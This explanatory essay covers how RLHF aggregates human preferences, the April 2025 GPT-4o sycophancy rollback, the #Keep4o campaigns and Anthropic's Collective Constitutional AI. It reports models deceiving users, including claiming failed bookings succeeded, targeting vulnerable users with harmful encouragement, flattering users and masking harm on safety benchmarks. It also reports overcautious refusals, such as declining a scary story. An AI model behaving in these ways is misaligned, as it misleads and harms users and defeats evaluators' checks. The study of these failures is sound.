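A's Borda score is only 0.51, however. B loses narrowly to A but beats C by 100 to 0, so its score is (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745. C scores 0.245. Preference training therefore gives B the highest reward. If C's reward is set at 0, the best fit is about 0.80 for A and 1.51 for B.

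| Pair | Users who prefer the first response | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards imply that two-thirds of users prefer B to A, but a majority actually prefers A. For each response, the errors in these implied preferences cancel out across its comparisons with the other two responses, as step 3 of the proof requires. If the language model starts equally likely to give any of the three responses, training at a strength of 5 makes it give B 97% of the time.

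A common step in preparing the data would reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each pair to a single label by majority vote before they fit the rewards. A then wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest reward. This amounts to another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Developers who discard minority labels as noise may not realise that they are also choosing a voting rule.

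### How many people have to lie

A's supporters can improve their result by pretending to dislike B. Suppose some of them report A over C over B, while everyone else stays honest. B's score starts at 0.745, and each false report lowers it by 0.005 and leaves A's at 0.51. After 47 false reports, B is level with A, so at least 48 of A's 51 supporters have to lie for A to win.

The number of liars must exceed the gap between the two scores multiplied by the number of rivals and the number of users. Here that threshold is 0.235 × 2 × 100 = 47. With a million users and the same mix of opinions, it would be 470,000. If the gap were 0.01, it would be enough for three of the 100 users to lie.

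Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though the incentive is usually tiny for one person acting alone. One false report slightly shifts the fitted rewards, which in turn shifts the trained model's probabilities. At a training strength of 5, the first lie in the example raises the probability of A by about a quarter of a percentage point, and almost all of that comes from B. With a million users, the effect would be ten thousand times smaller.

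At a strength of 1, the same lie can backfire. It lowers B by about 0.6 percentage points, but more of this goes to C, the response the liar likes least, than to A.

Coordinated lying has a similar risk. When 48 of A's supporters rank B last, C's score rises to 0.485. If six of B's supporters then pretend to prefer C to B, C wins with 0.515. Those six gain because they prefer C to A, while A's supporters get their true last choice.

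The example also assumes that everyone compares every pair. Annotators often see only a few pairs, and this lie matters only when someone compares B with C. More than nine in ten of A's supporters who saw that pair would have to lie. Paid annotators who work separately are unlikely to arrange this, but an organised campaign might.

### Paraphrases can change the winner

People who never submit a comparison can still influence the result by choosing which responses others compare. Suppose 70 users rank A over B over C, and 30 rank B over C over A. A wins with a Borda score of 0.70, B has 0.65, and C comes last. Now someone adds a paraphrase of C, and users split evenly between the two versions. A still has 0.70 because 70% of users prefer it to each rival. All users prefer B to both versions of C, so B's score rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.77. B now wins, even though no user has changed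 their ranking of the original three responses.

Language models make this problem likely because they often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding one such near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards the standard fit assigns to other responses. They suggest giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. If the two versions of C share the weight that C had alone, B's score falls back to 0.65 and A wins again.

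Procaccia and colleagues proved that their weighted fit is robust if people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses. They also tested it on one prompt, using language models in place of annotators. Adding copies to the dataset changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. The method still depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" might count as near-duplicates under a poor measure.

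### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

If every user prefers one response to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred one higher. Preference training guarantees this only if each response's reward can be adjusted independently. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features that many responses share, and it can then fail to rank the preferred response higher.

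Suppose a reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of two features, its length in hundreds of words and the quality of its evidence in points. Sixty users value a response at its length plus its evidence, and the other 40 value it at its evidence minus its length. In nearly all the comparisons, the two responses differ by 100 words and half a point of evidence, and the longer response has the better evidence half of the time. Length decides all of these comparisons for every user. Sixty per cent choose the longer response whatever its evidence, so the best fit gives length a weight of about 0.4 and evidence a weight of zero.

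Suppose response P is 10 words shorter than response Q and has 0.2 points more evidence. The first group values P 0.1 more than Q, and the second values it 0.3 more, so everyone prefers P. The reward model still scores Q higher because Q is longer. A larger weight on evidence would have put P first, but it would barely have improved the model's fit to the comparisons.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this kind of failure also occurs with penalties other than Bradley–Terry. For a broad family of penalties, there are features and users for which a reward model that adds up weighted features reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, investigated whether a more flexible reward model or better comparisons would help. According to Halpern and colleagues,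 Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Better data can prevent the failure in one idealised case, in which the responses in a pair differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. The comparisons in the example are far from this case, because differences like the one between P and Q are rare and small.

Changing the rule for combining preferences can also protect unanimous ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that Ge and colleagues built a version of the Copeland rule for weighted features that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. Real users rarely agree perfectly, so reversing a unanimous preference may do little direct harm. Still, developers can't assume that a reward model respects unanimous preferences, even though every standard voting rule does.

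### Comparisons don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company that offers a chatbot to help school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may lose the information that would have let them afford college.

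Suppose 80% of customers each gain 1 from the change and 20% each lose 10. The average customer is then worse off by 1.2. If the 20% each lost only 1, the average customer would be better off by 0.6. When people always choose the response they prefer, the comparisons split 80 to 20 in both cases, so the company can't tell which case it faces.

The hidden disagreement can also come from the instructions rather than the people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one, which revealed where the two criteria conflicted. By marking down responses with uncertain scores, they also made the model much less likely to favour answers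 to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. A wider range shows that people disagree about a response, but not which side cares more.

Inconsistent answers reveal something about how strong a preference is. A person who is almost indifferent between two responses might choose either one on different days, while a person with a strong preference nearly always makes the same choice. If a developer could question one person many times, the Bradley–Terry formula would recover the differences in how much that person values the responses. Pooling different people's answers destroys much of this information. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no method can guarantee rewards close to the annotators' average.

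### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They assume that each user places a value between 0 and 1 on every response, and that a user prefers *x* to *y* with probability *σ*(*β* × (value of *x* − value of *y*)). The number *β* describes how reliably people choose what they value more. Social welfare is the average value across users. The distortion of a training method is

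the highest average value any permitted model could achieve ÷ the average value the trained model achieves

in the worst possible case, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. A distortion of 3 means that in some population, users get only a third of the value they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99% of cases, which corresponds to a *β* of about 4.6. About 19% of users value response X at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The small group nearly always chooses X, while the large group chooses against it only 61% of the time, so every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. The comparisons therefore don't show that X has a higher average value than the others, 0.187 compared with 0.081. With many responses to choose from, a training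 method would find X only by luck, and users would usually get less than half of the value available.

From examples of this kind, Gölz and colleagues derived a lower limit that applies to every rule when each user makes one comparison and there are many responses:

lowest possible distortion = (*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*))

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards a lottery over responses rather than the highest reward, reaches this limit, but standard RLHF does not. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion in that case is at most the square of the limit and, for large *β*, at least about *β*, which is twice the limit.

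| *β* | Chance of choosing a response valued at 1 over one valued at 0 | Lower limit for any rule | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that at high *β*, choices follow people's rankings so closely that they no longer show how strong those preferences are. At a *β* of 10, a user whose values for two responses differ by 0.5 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, almost as often as a user whose preference is twice as strong.

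The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the loss far worse. Suppose *β* is 10 and there are three responses, F, G and H. One user in 5,000 values G at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values H at 1, F at 0.1 and G at 0. If people nearly always compare F and G with H rather than with each other, the rewards for F and G depend mainly on how often each beats H. G beats H about 2.5 times in 10,000, because of the few users who value it, and F about 2.2 times, so G gets a higher reward than F. Suppose also that the starting model hardly ever produces H and the penalty prevents training from changing this. Training then moves the model from F to G. Its average value to users becomes 0.0002, when it could have been 0.1, or 500 times as much.

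Gölz and colleagues proved that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with *β*. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Their results also cover direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

But the example only works if H appears in comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as F or G, even though the starting model almost never produces it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting model gives. The paper studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the compared responses come from the starting model itself, the distortion of this version is only proportional to *β*, which is within a constant factor of the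 best possible. Otherwise the loss grows with the mismatch, but it stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons of its own model's responses instead of reusing old comparisons from a very different model.

The same arithmetic applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit, so the model at the top is roughly the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues point out that another model could be considerably more useful to the average visitor. The ranking also depends on which models people compare, so they are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

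Asking each person for a second comparison can recover much of the missing information. When each user makes only one, an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart, as long as the developer records which answers came from the same person.

### Broadly acceptable or merely bland

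The Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves. Halpern and colleagues describe this as support for compromise, because a response that one group strongly dislikes will lose many of its comparisons. In the 51/49 example, 49 users rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If both groups value their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, A has an average value of 0.51. B's average is higher if A's supporters value B at 0.04 or more, so choosing B over the majority's favourite seems reasonable.

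Critics reply that the rule also rewards bland responses, which offend no one but are not much liked. Suppose B is a vague answer that A's supporters value at 0.1. B's own supporters value B at only 0.3, C at 0.2 and A at 0. B's average value is now about 0.2, and A's is still 0.51. But every user's ranking is the same as before, so B wins again with a score of 0.745.

A rule that uses only rankings can't choose B in the first case and A in the second. The better choice depends on what the default is for. For a warning on medical answers, a version that everyone can tolerate is probably better than one that pleases half the users and angers the rest. For jokes or fiction, choosing the compromise could leave everyone with something dull.

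## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users were rating replies in their own conversations, whereas paid annotators usually judge replies to prompts that a developer gives them.

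### What the update changed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, dated 29 April.

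The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory (details that ChatGPT carries over from a user's earlier conversations). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added another signal, based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's first account lists these ratings among its usual ways of shaping a model, so probably only their use as an extra reward signal was new.

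A thumbs rating records a user's approval or disapproval of a single reply, not a comparison between two, so a developer can't apply the Bradley–Terry formula directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta dealt with this for its chatbot. Researchers trained a reward model on users' "Love" reactions. Each training example contained up to ten turns of a conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the user had reacted. The researchers used this model alongside a reward model for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and another for safety. OpenAI gave no comparable details about GPT-4o in either account.

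The model's behaviour can depend heavily on the weight of each signal. Suppose the existing signals together score a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the two replies start out equally likely and the developer trains at a strength of 5, the model gives the candid reply 92% of the time without the thumbs signal, 73% with it at half weight, and 38% with it at full weight.

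### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knew that the update contained the thumbs signal and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was much less sure how the two were connected. Its "early assessment" was that the changes in the update, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

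OpenAI was more definite in its first account, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account includes a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the best test of the signal's effect. OpenAI also gave no figures for the signal's weight or the number of ratings used.

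Later writers have tended to leave out OpenAI's qualifications. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, write that OpenAI identified the thumbs signal as a contributing factor in the model's sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

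Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and A/B tests, and asked expert staff to try the model. In the A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

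The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery because they measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to produce replies that earn thumbs up, so a model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on these tests.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease should outweigh good results from users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

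After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, it promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Most of the changes give its staff more power to overrule the ratings, so the aggregation rule now depends more on judgements that outsiders can't inspect.

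### How honest ratings produce an unwanted default

A thumbs rating records whether a user liked one reply. The company then uses the ratings to decide how the model will reply to everyone. That is a different question, so even honest ratings can lead to a bad decision.

Suppose a user shows a model ten business plans, five good and five bad, and can't tell which are which. A candid model praises the good plans and criticises the bad ones. The user gives a thumbs up to 80% of the replies that praise a plan and 40% of those that criticise one, so the candid model gets a thumbs up for 60% of its replies. A model that praises every plan gets 80%, so training on the ratings favours praising every plan.

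Now suppose the user pursues every plan the model praises, gaining $1,000 from each good one and losing $1,500 on each bad one. The candid model leaves the user $5,000 better off, and the flattering model leaves them $2,500 worse off. Given the choice, the user would take the candid model, even though they had rated every reply honestly. Praise is useful only if the model sometimes withholds it, and a rating of a single reply cannot reflect whether it does.

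Ratings also don't measure what people want for others. Someone may like the model to agree with them but not with a stranger who is about to make a dangerous decision. Suppose each of a million users gains 1 from agreement in their own conversations and loses 3 because the model agrees with everyone else. If they all give a thumbs up to agreement, each ends up worse off by 2. As with Bob and Sally's radio station, each person acts reasonably, but the result is one that nobody wants.

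In both examples, a user could help improve the default by giving a thumbs down to flattery they had enjoyed. The rating would misrepresent their reaction to the reply, though it would more accurately reflect their view of the default. Few people would bother, because theirs would be one rating among millions.

The April update fits this pattern, though the public evidence doesn't prove it. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version, but user feedback and other signals from the two days after the release led OpenAI to conclude that something was wrong. Neither account shows whether the people who objected had earlier given a thumbs up to flattering replies.

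### Who rates replies, and what companies tell them

Most of what is publicly known about ChatGPT's raters comes from a survey of 526 users that Cooper and Zafiroglu ran in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They used social media, AI forums and a paid survey site to look for people who had given feedback, so the results don't measure how common rating is among all users. Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated reply and 29% had written comments. More than three-quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to give thumbs ratings.

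Only the 152 respondents who had written comments were asked about their motives. Their leading reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own type of use, reporting faults and suggesting features. Social and ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. Only 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI, so many were contributing to something like a public good without much sign that it made a difference. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any of the three feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

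Of the respondents who used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. At Meta, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one visit can contain many messages and Meta's users had to press and hold a reply to react. Still, the gap suggests that only a small minority of users rate replies often.

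A small group of keen users can also supply most of the ratings. Suppose 10,000 of a million users each rate 50 replies, while the other 990,000 average one rating per ten people. The keen 1% then provide 500,000 of the 599,000 ratings, or 83%. Unless the developer limits how much each person's ratings count, a keen user has 500 times as much influence as the average other user.

Companies rarely tell users how they will use their ratings. Frik and colleagues, working with the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, of which 32 collected feedback. Most did not indicate how the company would use a rating, including whether it would train the model for all users or only adjust suggestions for the person who sent it. Some showed an explanation, but usually only after the user had clicked a thumb, when the product had sometimes already sent the vote.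 The sample covered free products available in English, many from large companies that can afford good design.

Frik and colleagues recommend telling users how the company will use their feedback and stressing the benefit to the user, such as better or more customised suggestions. They argue that a phrase like "improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. For a shared model, however, stressing personal benefits could mislead users about how their feedback is used. Users who think they are adjusting only their own chatbot may reward flattery that they wouldn't want in everyone's.

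### Training on simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown how training on user ratings could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, these users approved or disapproved of its replies, and the researchers trained it on the ratings.

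The conversations covered four kinds of use. Users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist, sought advice about risky choices, asked about politics, or asked the model to book something. The booking tool failed, but users did not see the error. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

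At first, the model could exploit every simulated user's ratings. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background notes about these users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the notes about the others implied that they could make their own decisions. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

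In a simple vote on whether to encourage harmful behaviour, 98% of users would have voted against it and the vulnerable 2% for it. The majority's ratings didn't prevent the model from encouraging such behaviour because a shared model can respond differently to different conversations. The model learned how to behave in conversations with signs of dependence from ratings of those conversations, and the other ratings had little effect there. The average rating across all users would also not reveal the problem, since the vulnerable users were giving good ratings.

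The researchers tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, in some runs as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** Another language model checked the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

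Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

The experiments show what such training can do, not how often it does so in practice. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They call their setup for advice about risky choices unrealistic. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which preference training led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

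The GPT-4o update was a later case with real users. The behaviour was milder and OpenAI never fully established its cause, but user ratings again looked good before the release. OpenAI described a general shift towards agreement, so the incident is not evidence that a commercial model has learned to single out vulnerable users.

### When one user's votes matter

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes could change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone. This contradicts a common assumption among developers that millions of ratings will dilute any one person's.

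This is compatible with an honest vote having a tiny influence, because a vote's influence depends on how many people rate the same question. If only 20 ratings bear on a question, one more can change the average by about a twentieth. Honest users rate whatever replies they happen to receive, and most of their ratings concern things that many others also rate. A person who wants to manipulate the model can plan their ratings to produce a particular result, and the size of the user base offers little protection on matters that hardly anyone else rates.

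### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Like a comparison, a thumbs up doesn't show how much a user cares. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users showed how much they cared by protesting in public.

On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew the older models from ChatGPT with no notice period, as Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 8 August, after many complaints, chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

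The people who protested publicly were probably a tiny fraction of those affected. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. They came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, though others protested in other languages and on other sites. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described relying on it for work.

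Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Posts that described having a choice taken away were more likely to use the language of rights, but this association can't show what caused the protest.

The campaign may have succeeded because OpenAI could satisfy the protesters without overruling anyone else. GPT-5 remained the default, and subscribers who preferred GPT-4o could select it. Since subscribers no longer all had to use the same model, the protesters didn't need a majority. They could also stop paying, which costs a company more than a thumbs down does. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that the reversal came as users were cancelling subscriptions.

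After GPT-4o returned, each decision to select it served as a kind of vote on its future. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI didn't publish the number of people this represented. If ChatGPT had 700 million users, it would be about 700,000 people, slightly more than took part in Facebook's last vote.

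The 0.1% figure is an imperfect measure of support. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the share among people who could choose it was probably higher. Wu also reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected, so people who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. Many of the campaigners valued GPT-4o for these conversations.

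The announcement gave users about two weeks' notice. The protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. This time OpenAI kept to its decision and retired the model on the planned date. However, business and education customers could still use it in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

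According to OpenAI, feedback from people who campaigned for GPT-4o's return directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, their help with creative work and the controls that let users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

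## Public panels that write a model's principles

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were self-selected, but a developer can also select a sample of the public and ask them how its models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked a similar number of people around the world to judge example responses.

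### How the public's statements became a constitution

Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons in preference training. People can therefore influence the model by writing principles, without rating any responses.

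Huang, Liao and colleagues report the experiment in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many participants sent in spam or off-topic statements. The filter solved that problem, but it also left out people who paid little attention to AI.

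Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before writing their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil.

The researchers did not simply pick the statements with the most support. Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, with roughly 65% and 35% of the participants. It then scores each statement by its group-aware consensus, which for two groups is

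group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that at least one group has nobody who agrees. Passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing does. Suppose 650 people are in group A and 350 in group B, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Group-aware consensus |
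|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 88.2% | 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The experiment's cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution, although more people agreed with the first.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, but this is only partly right, because a minority group can block a statement. In the example, 97 members of group B are enough to keep out one that everybody else supports. However, a minority can't get its own statement in unless most of the other group agrees. The formula therefore favours statements that hardly anyone objects to, much as the Borda count does in preference training.

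The public constitution doesn't cover questions that divided the two groups. It leaves out a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither reached consensus. The constitution also has no rule for conflicts between principles. One principle favours the "most creative" response and another the "least scary" one, so the model has to resolve the conflict when a user wants a horror story.

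### The path of one statement

One participant wrote that AI should be accessible for people with disabilities. This idea had no close match in Anthropic's own constitution, so it is a good test of whether a member of the public can change a model. Staff made decisions at every stage of its path:

1. **Choosing the participants.** The team decided to ask American adults, and wrote the screening questions.
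2. **Setting the examples.** Researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a useful rule looked like.
3. **Moderating.** The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to keep, using criteria that it had agreed with Anthropic. It also reworded some of them.
4. **Selecting.** The researchers chose the consensus formula and the cut-off. Two of them split the statements into separate ideas by hand.
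5. **Merging.** Three people combined this statement with two others about disability.
6. **Rewording.** The team turned the merged statement into an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".
7. **Training.** Anthropic supplied the prompts and the grader model, and decided how much the harmlessness data should count.
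8. **Releasing.** Anthropic decided whether the public would ever use the model.

The sixth step may have changed the participant's meaning. A participant who asked for accessibility might have meant, for example, that the product should work with a screen reader, but the principle can only help the grader choose between two pieces of text.

The cut-off depended more on the length of Anthropic's constitution than on public opinion. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a document that their training method could handle and that they could compare with the original. A longer company constitution would have let in more of the public's ideas. Half of all the statements scored above 0.70, so many probably fell just short of the cut-off.

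Merging duplicate statements also removed information about how many people had raised the same point. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. It merged them partly because participants saw only some of the statements, so several people could submit the same idea without knowing it.

The seed statements probably mattered more than the researchers suggest. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that 21 seeds among 275 statements made a material difference. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution in nearly the same words, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have proposed the same things unprompted, since most people oppose torture and racism. Still, the seeds account for some of the overlap between the public constitution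 and Anthropic's, which the researchers estimate at about 50% of the concepts.

### How much one vote counted

A single participant's vote could decide whether a statement passed. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, which is at most 139 votes per statement on average, or about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 77 of the 90 and 41 of the 49 agree with a statement, its score is 0.716, just below the cut-off. If one person in the smaller group then switches from disagreeing to agreeing, the score rises to 0.733 and the statement passes.

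The rule also gave participants a possible reason to misreport their views. There was room for only 95 ideas, so a participant could help a favourite statement by disagreeing with competing ones they mildly liked. But to do this well, they would have needed to know the formula and how others were voting, and a wrong guess would have kept out a principle they wanted.

### What changed in the model

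Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the 75 public principles and the other the 58 in Anthropic's own document, called the standard constitution. An early version answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, because the training rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
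|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating from human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The first three differences are negligible. Huang and colleagues call the fourth barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier account reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues' paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model the raters preferred. The 22-point gap is small, because on this scale it means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time.

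The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. The difference was especially large for disability, and the researchers think the emphasis on accessibility may explain this. If they are right, a few participants' statements changed the model in a way the company's own list had not.

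The public constitution also stresses objectivity, and some of the model's answers reflect this. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. But the public model seems to have declined to answer political opinion questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Both models remained slightly closer to liberals' views than to conservatives', so using a politically mixed panel did not remove this lean.

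Participants probably didn't intend some of the other effects. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. The principle calling for the "least scary" response explains the refusal, but people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than scary stories.

These examples show that the models differed, but they don't show how reliably either one followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. For example, a principle about disability has little effect if none of the training prompts are relevant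 to it.

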